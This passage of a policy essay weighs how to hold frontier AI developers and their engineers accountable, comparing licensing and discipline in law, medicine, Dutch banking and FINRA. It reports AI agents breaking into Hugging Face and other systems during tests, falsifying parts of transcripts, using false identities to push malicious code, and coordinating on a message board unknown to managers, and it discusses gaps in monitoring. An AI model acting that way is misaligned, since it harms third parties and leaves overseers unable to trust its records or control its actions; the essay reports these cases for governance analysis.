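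Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law. That comes closest to what the 2024 letter asked for. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the next one convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

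A reporting duty can easily miss the incidents it is meant to cover. According to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The bill would require developers to report a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and a model's hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, and so were the Claude models in all four of Anthropic's break-ins.

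Federal law could also weaken state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

California has no official count yet of how often employees use any of these protections. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on the reports that SB 53 covers. A low figure will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that engineers see few dangers or that they see dangers but don't trust the reporting channel.

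### What an outside reviewer could conclude

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and METR's reviews of the August 2026 edition are among the best public examples of inspection at a frontier developer. Anthropic claimed that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR gave its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

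The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This result is more useful than a pass or a fail because it shows that the same evidence will be less reassuring as the models become more capable.

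Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. Some of the secrecy may have been justified, since a description of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them, and this is a reason to let an inspector read the withheld material.

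Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could say whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they would not have seen any error that the report left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

More access led METR to a sharper finding about two weeks later. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A regulator would want to hear about such a disagreement, and an outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for raising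 it.

METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, on terms that OpenAI set. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May, the company's own investigation and its planned reforms. METR could therefore describe how the agents had behaved but could not judge what a disciplinary board would most want to know, whether staff should have stopped them earlier.

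METR took no payment for this work, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also worried that if its report was too harsh, other developers might not invite investigators in after their next incident. METR wrote that this concern had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its findings.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, ties that would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. The criticism of its independence is also fair, but it would apply at least as strongly to a board of licensed AI engineers,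 who would come from the same small field.

### AI and the three requirements of inspection

In law and medicine, inspection worked best when someone other than the person under inspection kept the records, and the inspector had a standard to judge them against and a legal right to see them. A frontier AI agent's transcript can contain every command the agent ran and much of its reasoning, which is far more than a hospital chart records about a surgeon. But the developer creates and stores the transcripts and decides which to hand over. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Independent records exist mainly where an agent's activity reaches someone else's systems, as in Hugging Face's logs of more than 17,000 events.

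Random checks would also be harder than in New Jersey, where 1.5% of audits find serious violations. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. An inspector who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six, and would have needed roughly 15,400 for an even chance. Inspectors will have to use automated searches, and should test them by planting known failures and counting how many they find. Inspectors could learn more from small samples by checking something more common than break-ins, such as whether a test environment was really cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later ran automated checks on its recent tests and found various faulty configurations, none of which had led to external harm.

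The standard is the weakest of the three. Unlike the balance of a trust account, "low risk" is a judgement on which informed people differ. Developers set some firmer thresholds for themselves, but they can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of its thresholds, including the one for automated AI research. A profession could hardly discipline an engineer for failing to meet a threshold that the employer has changed, so it would need tests that the companies can't rewrite.

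METR had no right to see companies' records and relied on whatever access each company chose to give. The terms have been improving. For METR's investigation of the Claude break-ins, Anthropic agreed to eight weeks of wide access, with an option to extend, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, although a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

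According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident should cover which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, which is too long for routine inspection but would suit a serious incident that a company has already found.

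### The best case for complaints

Outsiders can still help bring failures to light. Hugging Face found an attack by some of the most capable AI agents within days, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic to search its logs, where it found three break-ins nobody had reported. A victim that detects an attack may therefore help expose failures at companies it has never dealt with. A complaint system that published its findings could do the same across all developers at once.

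Individuals helped too. In AISI's test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A project maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. Both needed to be suspicious at the right moment, but neither needed access to a company's records. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

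Complaints can even expose problems in a developer's supply chain. A tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at outside vendors who had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. An annual inspection would probably have come too late, and a regulator spends almost nothing on complaints until they arrive.

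These are strong reasons for an AI regulator to make complaints easy, protect the people who make them and require companies to answer. Outsiders are likely to become more useful as agents do more work on other people's systems, because outsiders will then hold the logs of more of the agents' failures. But evidence of the skipped test and the missing filter will remain inside the company. Even a victim as capable as Hugging Face could give a disciplinary board a server address and some stolen credentials, but could not name an engineer.

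## Holding individual engineers responsible inside large companies

To discipline an engineer, a board needs to know that she was responsible for the work and have a standard to judge it against. When a New Jersey auditor finds money missing from a lawyer's client account, both are usually clear. At a frontier AI developer, specialists disagree about what careful work looks like, and dozens of people may have contributed to the same decision.

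### What standard a board could apply

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether courts should judge AI developers as they judge doctors or as they judge everyone else. He writes about lawsuits, but a disciplinary board would face the same choice.

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. In a malpractice case against a professional, the jury may decide only whether the defendant departed from the field's customary practice, and expert witnesses normally have to establish what that practice is. A minority approach also counts as customary if a recognised school of practitioners follows it. Choi points out that this standard can be stricter or laxer than a jury's own judgment would be. It exists because juries would otherwise blame doctors too easily whenever a patient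 died.

In Choi's view, an occupation should get this treatment if its practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, some bad outcomes are therefore unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway.

Disagreement among experts is therefore a reason to use the professional standard. Choi doubts that the standard suits AI engineers partly because they may come to agree more than ordinary programmers do. Programmers write every path that a program can follow, and nobody can test them all. AI developers choose settings and data, and the training process builds the model. Most of the settings have worked before, and developers can measure the result on data they held back from training. If experts settled on a baseline for this work, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care instead. Sharma is therefore only half right to attribute Choi's doubts to the field's youth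 and lack of consensus.

Choi writes that the field's remaining choices are still guided "more by folk wisdom than by scientific understanding", and for that reason he leans towards the professional standard. But he is unsure whether society needs the service. In the early days of aviation, courts held aircraft operators strictly liable, so they paid for crash damage however careful they had been. This changed as flying became ordinary. Choi recommends strict liability for AI too, until AI becomes essential.

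AI has become much more ordinary since Choi wrote, which weakens that objection. The agreement he hoped for has also been hard to reach for frontier systems. Held-back data is a good test of a system that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, but Choi concedes that open-ended output is much harder to check, and OpenAI's standard tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. By his conditions, the case for a professional standard is stronger now than it was in 2024.

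Custom might not be a demanding standard, though. According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new scholarship, OpenAI could use it as a defence. Because the industry has few norms for responsible release, the company could argue that it does more to prevent harm than most similar companies, and so more than custom requires. A board that judged engineers by custom would have the same problem, because it could not find an engineer in breach for skipping a test that every developer skipped.

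Sharma replies that a profession would create the missing standards. Choi partly agrees, at least about software. In an earlier article, which Sharma quotes, Choi wanted courts to treat programmers as professionals to give them "a prospective incentive" to develop proper customs. But he also stresses that licences and codes of ethics are neither necessary nor sufficient for courts to apply the professional standard. A legislature that licensed AI engineers would therefore have to write that standard into the law to be sure that courts applied it.

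Unlike a jury, a board can write a rule before a case arises. It could require engineers to run a listed set of tests and record every result, without anyone having to agree on how much risk is tolerable. Such a rule would catch engineers who skipped a test or hid a result, and a board could probably write it within a year or two. It wouldn't settle whether a company should release a model after an honest but worrying result, and specialists may disagree about that for a long time. Choi also doubts whether society should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its most prominent members think self-governance can't work.

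### One release and many decisions

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at chemistry. The details are invented, but the division of work is realistic.

| Stage | What happened | What the person could tell a board |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An engineer removed most, but not all, of the texts about poisons | She used the same filter as other developers |
| Training | A team trained the model with settings that had worked before | Nobody could have predicted from the settings what it would learn |
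| Evaluation | A tester found that the model sometimes gave dangerous help, and reported it | He found the problem and told his managers |
| Security | An engineer built a filter that stopped 95% of dangerous requests in tests | She reported the other 5% |
| Decision | An executive read both reports and approved the release | The remaining risk looked small beside the benefits, and no rule forbade it |

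A few months later, someone uses the model to poison a stranger. Every engineer did competent work and told the truth about it. If anyone breached a duty, it was the executive who accepted a known risk, and most licensing proposals wouldn't require her to hold a licence.

The board could discipline the engineers for not refusing to take part, but that would punish the tester who found the danger. It could apply the rule that Sharma takes from the Hyatt Regency collapse and hold whoever gave final approval responsible for everything, which would at least identify someone to discipline. But a building code specified the load the Hyatt walkway had to carry, and the walkway could carry only a fraction of it. An engineer who seals such a design violates the code even if he thinks the risk is worth taking. No similar code sets a limit for the chemistry model, so a board would have to decide after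 the poisoning that 5% had been too much.

The lack of a standard is therefore much of why nobody seems to be to blame. If a rule required the filter to stop 99% of dangerous requests, anyone who knowingly approved a filter that stopped only 95% would have broken it. Without such a rule, a signature mostly identifies someone to blame, and a company might be tempted to have a junior employee sign.

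A board would handle plain misconduct much better. If the tester had deleted the worrying result, or the security engineer had never switched the filter on, the board could probably find out who did it and when from the company's records. Software companies keep detailed logs of who changed what, and few law offices have anything comparable.

Many failures fall between an honest decision and plain misconduct. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI staff responding to a security alert advised that a test did not need to stop, while the managers responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board. A disciplinary board could punish the staff for poor advice or the managers for not knowing, but each group could fairly reply that it had lacked some of the relevant information. Hadley (2022) writes in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence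 in the United States* that AI incidents can rarely be traced to one team member or action.

Some of the people involved may not work for the developer. Choi notes that companies often reuse data sets that others compiled, or have low-skilled workers label the data. If a mislabelled data set caused the failure, the board might find that the person responsible was a contractor in another country who had never held a licence.

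A surgeon is usually easier to hold responsible than an engineer at a large company, because she decides to operate, performs the operation and signs the notes. Patients normally agree to known risks beforehand, so medicine has an accepted answer to who may accept a risk, but companies don't ask the public before releasing a model. A lawyer who practises alone is easier still to hold responsible, because the same person accepts the clients, keeps the accounts and handles the deadlines. The contrast can be overstated, since hospital staff often share work too.

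### An illustration with 5,000 engineers

Lawyers' disciplinary records give a rough idea of how many employed engineers a board might punish. If frontier developers had 5,000 licensed engineers and a board disciplined them as often as states publicly discipline lawyers, about 0.25% a year, it would sanction 12 or 13 of them annually.

But almost none of the engineers would work alone. In Rozema's data, the 70% of lawyers who are not sole practitioners received only 44% of the discipline, so their rate is lower:

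0.25% × (44 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.16% a year

At that rate, the board would publicly sanction about eight engineers a year. If all 5,000 were sole practitioners, it would sanction 23.

This number is only an illustration, and the true one could easily be lower. The lawyers outside solo practice include many in firms of two or three, whose clients know which lawyer is responsible for a mistake. Frontier developers are more like the largest firms, which can often deal with a mistake privately. Engineers also have no clients of their own to complain about them. American doctors, most of whom are employees, receive about 0.81 serious sanctions a year per 1,000 licences. At that rate, the 5,000 engineers would receive about four a year.

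The number could also be higher if a law required companies to report breaches or if inspectors searched the logs. When New Jersey began auditing lawyers' accounts, it found hundreds who were dishonest or careless. Precise rules would make breaches easier to prove, and a single scandal involving an entire team could sharply raise the figure for that year.

### Engineers and programmers without licences

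Although American states have licensed engineers for more than a century, most of the country's engineers don't need a licence. Engineers who offer their services to the public, such as the designer of a bridge, generally need one, but most states have an industrial exemption that generally covers those who work on their own employer's products. A car company can therefore have unlicensed engineers design its brakes. The usual justification is that the company answers for the product to regulators and in court.

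If a state added AI to its existing engineering law but kept the exemption for work on an employer's own products, the law would leave out nearly everyone at a frontier developer, because the AI models they work on are their employer's products.

Legislators can narrow the exemption, though they may not act until after a disaster. In September 2018, a mistake during the replacement of old gas pipes north of Boston sent high-pressure gas into homes, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. No licensed engineer had approved the plans. By the end of the year, Massachusetts had passed a law requiring one to approve such work. Gas work was a sensible place to begin because the field already had licensed engineers and well-understood pressure limits.

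Software engineers had a chance to become a licensed profession and showed little interest. Hadley recounts that Texas began to license them in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing as "premature" and thought it unlikely to make software more reliable. In 2013 the national council that writes engineering exams introduced one for software. Only 81 candidates took it in five sittings, and the council dropped it in April 2019.

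Hadley thinks this history makes licences for AI developers unpromising. It is evidence that programmers won't seek a licence for its own sake. But almost no one needed the licence to get a job, because Texas had broad exemptions, few other states showed interest and enforcement was limited. Medicine might also attract few exam candidates if anyone could practise it without passing. The licence's failure shows that a voluntary licence would probably achieve very little, and that supporters of a compulsory one can't count on the profession to campaign for it.

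### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands has gone further than any of these examples by disciplining the individual employees of large companies. After the financial crisis, Dutch consumers' trust in the financial sector fell from 53% in 2009 to 26% in 2014. The government made senior bankers swear an oath of integrity, then extended the requirement to almost all bank employees. Since April 2015, the law has required banks to place their staff under an independent disciplinary system.

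The Dutch Banker's Oath system has no licences, but its Disciplinary Committee can ban people from working in banking. NL Times' *Gambling, ethics issues prompt three dismissals over Banker's Oath violations* (2017) describes three bans of six to eighteen months. One of the employees had befriended an 85-year-old customer with mild dementia, taken €4,750 from her account and gambled it away.

*Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024) examined the system's record up to the end of 2023. A director screens the reports, investigates the plausible ones and decides which to take to the committee. He received 1,296 reports in almost nine years, and the committee issued 214 rulings. Banks had about 69,000 employees, so the annual rate was roughly one ruling for every 2,800 employees. At that rate, the 5,000 imaginary engineers would receive fewer than two rulings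 a year, or just over two including the cases the director settled.

Of the 214 rulings, 76 concerned staff who had copied customers' signatures, and the committee delivered 61 of those on a single day. Herregodts and colleagues found 141 other published rulings. In 42 of them, the complaint was that the employee had looked at customers' accounts without a business reason. The committee upheld 131 of the 141 complaints at least in part, and 101 ended in bans of two weeks to three years.

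The rulings usually omit job titles, but Herregodts and colleagues infer from the offences that many of the employees held front-line jobs serving customers. More senior people sometimes faced complaints too, as in three cases decided in 2022 over a proposal for a chief executive's pay. In the signature affair, however, the director dropped five cases against managers because they had too little personal involvement, while the committee banned staff who had done the copying. The director may have been right about each manager, but when dozens of people break the same rule, something higher in the organization has probably gone wrong too, and the disciplinary system had no way to address it.

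The director told the researchers that in the larger cases much goes wrong and people work at cross purposes, so it is clear that something failed but not who was responsible. He has dropped cases because he could not establish which of several people was at fault. In 2018 the public sent him about 220 reports after news that a bank had paid a criminal penalty under money-laundering law. The system's website later made it clearer that a report must concern an individual employee.

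The Netherlands created the Disciplinary Committee for cases in which a banker weighs a customer's interests against the bank's, but its chair said the committee almost never sees them. The director thinks extending the system to cover banks as well as people is worth considering. Most interviewees saw no need, and some argued that regulators already supervise the banks.

The bans still have some value. In 114 of the 141 cases, the employee had already left the bank by the time of the ruling, and other banks can check a register before hiring. An AI board could likewise stop an engineer who had falsified test results from taking the same job at a competitor.

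There is less evidence that the oath makes bankers behave better. DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reports that, according to Dutch researchers, two-thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. Similarly, in the ACM experiment, reading a code of ethics made no measurable difference to programmers' decisions. But the survey came out in March 2016, when the Disciplinary Committee had ruled on at most one or two cases. It therefore shows how little an oath does without discipline, but not whether the later bans made bankers take it more seriously.

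### Disciplining a whole firm

If the fault lies in how a company works, the obvious alternative is to discipline the company, as engineering boards already do in some states. After the Hyatt collapse, Missouri revoked two engineers' licences, and their firm lost its authority to practise engineering there.

Lawyers' regulators mostly discipline individual lawyers. The law professor Ted Schneyer argued in 1991 that this made little sense for large firms, where lawyers work in teams and much misconduct comes from weak supervision or poor systems for detecting conflicts of interest. New Jersey had required firms since 1984 to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their lawyers follow the rules, and New York adopted a similar rule in 1996.

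Regulators in both states have seldom used the power, and the cases tend to end in a reprimand or censure. In 1998, for example, New Jersey's supreme court reprimanded a firm over how it had sought clients after a gas pipeline explosion. Complaints usually name an individual lawyer, and investigators are used to pursuing individuals. Closing a firm, the heaviest penalty, is also hard to do because it would punish clients and colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

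Around 2000, an American Bar Association commission considered extending the association's model rules to firms but dropped the idea, partly because it feared that individual partners would feel less responsible. The fear is reasonable, but New Jersey and New York can discipline both the lawyer and the firm, so they don't have to choose between them. Their experience suggests that the power to punish a firm does little if the regulator still waits for someone to complain about an individual lawyer. New South Wales seems to have had more success by making incorporated law firms assess their own management before anything went wrong.

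### Regulating the company and keeping the right to refuse

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for applying AI rules to companies. It compares this with regulating particular models or uses of AI. It doesn't discuss personal licences, but many of its reasons apply to them as well.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies that spend a lot on AI research, and their sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion a year. Earlier bills covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but developers soon found ways to make smaller models more capable. A spending threshold would cover very few companies, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. It would also avoid the problem of defining an AI engineer, which Sharma leaves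 to her licensing board.

They also argue that some of the gravest risks don't come from any one model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet new staff who then sabotage its safety systems. It might quietly abolish an internal committee that was meant to prevent such failures. Two models could each be fairly safe alone but dangerous together, for example if one is a capable agent and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon. The engineers responsible for each model could then have met every professional standard, and only someone who oversaw both could have seen the danger.

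Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which can make a safe product risky overnight by mismanaging themselves. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous because of what their maker does after they leave the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible duties without endorsing a particular set. A company might have to disclose dangerous capabilities, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to its directors, or bring in independent auditors before a risky decision. An inspector could check whether a company had met any of these duties without first finding an engineer at fault.

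Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with that, as they do in banking and bankruptcy law. They worry more that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to that. Personal licences could in principle cover engineers at those smaller companies too, but a board would struggle to enforce them against people who build models abroad or without pay.

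Supporters of personal licences can reply that rules for companies don't help an engineer whose manager orders her to break them, but the risk of losing a licence gives her grounds to refuse. Sharma adds that employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and so would have a financial reason not to give such orders.

The right to refuse would be most useful against a plain breach. If the code requires a test and a manager wants to skip it, the engineer can point to the rule. It would help much less with the chemistry model. An engineer who thought a 95% filter too weak could refuse to approve it, but her manager could look for a colleague who sincerely thought it good enough. Under the customary standard that Sharma favours, the colleague would be safe from discipline as long as a respectable minority of the profession agreed with him.

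A legislature could also protect engineers who refuse to approve a release, without licensing anyone. It could forbid a company to release a model until a named employee had certified that the required tests were complete, and forbid the company to punish her for declining. The company would be penalized for releasing a model without the certificate. Licensing would add a personal penalty, because an engineer who certified falsely could lose the right to do the same job anywhere else.

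## Whether professions and industries punish their own members

An engineer can cite her licence as a reason to refuse an order only if people believe her board would punish her for obeying it. Most of the board would be fellow engineers, and some might work for the company that gave the order. Disciplinary statistics show how seldom lawyers' and doctors' boards impose sanctions, but not how board members reason about a proven offender. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, the Vanderbilt law professor who doubts that discipline removes bad practitioners, studied that reasoning by listening to board members.

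### What Allensworth found in Tennessee

For her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth spent several years attending meetings of Tennessee licensing boards and interviewing people involved. The boards govern occupations from hairdressing to medicine, and she found that they could be very strict with applicants but forgiving towards people who already had licences. Some doctors kept or regained their licences after sexually abusing patients or prescribing opioids dangerously.

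She attributes this more to sympathy than to corruption. A board member can easily imagine being in the position of a colleague who trained for a decade and has a family to support. Members tend to believe in second chances and often treat misconduct as something a course or a treatment programme can fix. They also see the offender asking for mercy, but not the patients he may harm later.

*Doctors Playing Lawyers* (2025), an article Allensworth co-wrote, describes the board members who make these decisions as busy volunteers with no experience of policy, regulation or judging cases. In American courts, by contrast, a judge, a jury or both almost always make the decision. Licensing boards cover more workers than all the country's unions combined, yet the article notes that legal scholars have hardly studied how boards discipline them.

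Observations of one state's boards can't establish how often boards elsewhere behave this way. But they show, as the statistics don't, that a board can know about a breach, have the evidence to prove it and still let the offender return to work.

Allensworth would abolish licences for work that poses little danger to the public. Where a licence is worth keeping, she wants people from outside the profession to have much more say over discipline. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* recommends something like the British system, which requires more legal expertise, written guidance for decisions and more lay members.

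### The case for judgement by peers

The need for expertise, the usual argument for judgement by peers, is a reason to include them on disciplinary panels but a weaker reason to give them most of the votes. Outsiders can hear expert witnesses, as juries do in malpractice trials. Expertise matters least where the facts are plain, as when a panel decides whether a doctor who assaulted a patient should see more patients. Another argument for peers is that professionals may accept a harsh verdict more readily from people who have done the work.

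The argument from rehabilitation has better evidence. McLellan and colleagues (2008) followed 904 doctors who had entered treatment programmes for alcohol or drug problems in sixteen American states. Of the 802 whose outcomes were known, 647 completed treatment and returned to supervised practice. Urine tests over five years detected misuse in only 126 of them. After five years, 79% of the 802 held a licence and were working. Striking off every addicted doctor would have ended hundreds of useful careers and might have led others to hide their addiction.

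However, those doctors had to give urine samples for years, so the programmes didn't rely on a colleague's impression that they had recovered. No such test exists for dishonesty or sexual misconduct. An AI board could reasonably give a second chance to an engineer who had falsified a safety result if someone independently reran her tests for the next few years, so that the board didn't have to rely on trust.

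### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Boards that are slow to act against members may be much quicker to act against competitors. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Around 2003, non-dentists began offering teeth whitening in the state, often at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board. According to the Supreme Court's later opinion, most of the complaints were chiefly about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentist providers and makers of whitening products to stop, and the non-dentists left the market.

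The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with breaking antitrust law. The board claimed the immunity that state agencies normally have, but the Supreme Court rejected this claim by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, must have the power to veto or change it, and may not compete in the same market. The dissenting justices thought that a board created by the state to regulate dentistry was plainly part of the state, whoever sat on it.

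The ruling potentially affected most of the country's licensing boards. In a 2017 article, Allensworth counted 1,790 boards and found that state law required 85% of them to have a majority of members who were active in the profession they licensed.

But the ruling does little about leniency. A board that lets a dangerous dentist keep working adds to competition, which antitrust law does not prohibit. The case is most relevant to AI where a board controls entry. If a state board run by employees of the largest developers decided who could train a model, it would need the kind of supervisor the Court described, and smaller developers would have good reason to watch the board's decisions.

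### Lay members and outside regulators in Britain

Britain has gone beyond supervising the professions and reduced their share of seats on the bodies that regulate them. The General Medical Council once had 104 members, most of them doctors, many elected by other doctors. The inquiry into Harold Shipman's murders criticised it for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients'. Since 2009 the council has had equal numbers of doctors and laypeople, all appointed rather than elected. In 2012 it moved hearings to a separate tribunal service, whose panels include doctors and laypeople. Another body can appeal to the courts if it thinks any health regulator's tribunal has been too lenient, so doctors are no longer the only ones who can challenge a decision.

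Lawyers in England and Wales went through a similar change. The Law Society used to both represent and discipline solicitors. A 2007 law moved regulation to a separate authority, overseen by a board with a lay majority. Queensland in Australia had already moved discipline from the bar to a new independent agency in 2004. The Practice notes that much of the world still leaves discipline to the profession, as the United States largely does.

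The best evidence that the British model changes outcomes comes from *Doctors Playing Lawyers*. It uses two hand-coded sets of disciplinary cases, one from an American state and one from the United Kingdom, and finds that British outcomes are harsher. The article calls them "more appropriately harsh", which adds its own judgement to that factual finding.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from lay members. British panels also have detailed guidance on sanctions and more legal expertise, and British examiners close or settle many cases before a hearing, which leaves the worse ones for the panels. Simply comparing sanctions before and after the council lost its medical majority wouldn't isolate the effect of lay members either. In 2008, just before that change, the council lowered its standard of proof from criminal to civil, which by itself should have made sanctions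 more common.

Harsher discipline can also harm the people under investigation. A review for the General Medical Council found that 28 doctors died by suicide or suspected suicide while under its investigation between 2005 and 2013. Many were already ill, so it is unclear from this figure how many deaths the investigations caused, but the deaths are a strong reason to decide cases quickly and to treat sick doctors differently from dishonest ones.

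Overall, the evidence moderately favours taking majority control away from the profession. This fits Law and Hansen's finding that American medical boards independent of the rest of state government, and those with more staff, disciplined more doctors. An AI board could adopt the British design from the start, when there would be fewer entrenched members to resist it than there were in Britain.

### How the brokers' regulator works

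Most AI proposals copy the brokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA covers more than 3,000 firms and more than 600,000 people, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong.

FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often, without waiting for a complaint. They read trading records, customer files and emails, and FINRA's rules let them demand documents and testimony from the firm and its employees. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. A board that licensed only AI engineers would have no such power over their employers.

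Even so, examiners with the right to look can still fail to act. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its predecessor had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 that certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's firm might be fraudulent. Stanford's scheme went on until 2009 and cost investors billions of dollars. Staff had doubted whether they had jurisdiction over the certificates, which an offshore bank issued. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if its rules covered only released models and the danger came from one a company used internally.

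### Financial advisers who offend again

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public register of brokers to trace every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Misconduct here includes settled customer complaints, findings by regulators and courts, and firings after an allegation. The figures therefore count some advisers who did nothing wrong and leave out those who committed misconduct that their customers never noticed.

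About a third of the advisers with a record had offended more than once, and an adviser with a past offence was five times as likely to commit a new one as the average adviser. Half of the disciplined lawyers in Rozema's data reoffended.

Employers did react. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. But 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, which means that about 72% of offenders were still working in it:

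50% who kept their jobs + (50% × 44%) who found new ones = 72%

The new employers tended to pay less and already employed more offenders. Egan, Matvos and Seru think that some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and serve customers who don't check records. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly people or low levels of education.

Firing an adviser protects the public only if no other firm hires him. Unlike an employer, FINRA can bar an adviser from every firm, but it bars only a small share of the people in the data. Under a rule in force since 2022, it can also impose extra restrictions on firms with far more misconduct on their records than similar firms, including making them set money aside. The rule is a sensible response to firms that hire many offenders, though it came many years after those firms could first be identified from the records.

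### Why the SEC punished FINRA's predecessor

FINRA took its present form in 2007, but the argument over who should control it is older. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The SEC (1996) found that by 1990 NASD had information that many stocks were "quoted almost invariably in even-eighths". If every dealer avoids the odd eighths, the gap between the buying and selling price can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250 to the gap, compared with as little as $125 if dealers had used every eighth.

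NASD also had evidence that some dealers retaliated against others who offered better prices, but it did not investigate thoroughly. The pattern became a public scandal only in 1994, after two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found it in price records. The main problem was therefore NASD's failure to act against its members, since it had known about the conduct for years.

The SEC attributed NASD's failures partly to the dealers' "undue influence" over regulation. Many dealers had refused to trade at the prices they quoted or had reported their trades late, and NASD didn't adequately enforce its rules against either. It was tougher on some firms that wanted to join, holding them to criteria that weren't in its rules. Allensworth describes Tennessee's boards as likewise stricter with newcomers than with members.

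The SEC's order of August 8, 1996, censured NASD and imposed fourteen undertakings. NASD had to take decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute away from committees of members and leave them solely to its regulatory staff. Professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary cases. NASD also had to build an audit trail, a time-stamped record of every order from the moment a customer placed it, so that investigators could reconstruct what dealers had done. The SEC sought no fine because NASD had committed to spending $100 million over five years on better surveillance and more staff.

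The order required the board to have "at least fifty percent independent public and non-industry membership", which is less than the public majority people often remember. NASD had begun reviewing its governance in November 1994, according to an SEC notice (1997), and a plan before the SEC in July 1996, a month before the order, already called for a non-industry majority. "Non-industry" was a broader category than "public", and as few as two of the governors had to be public.

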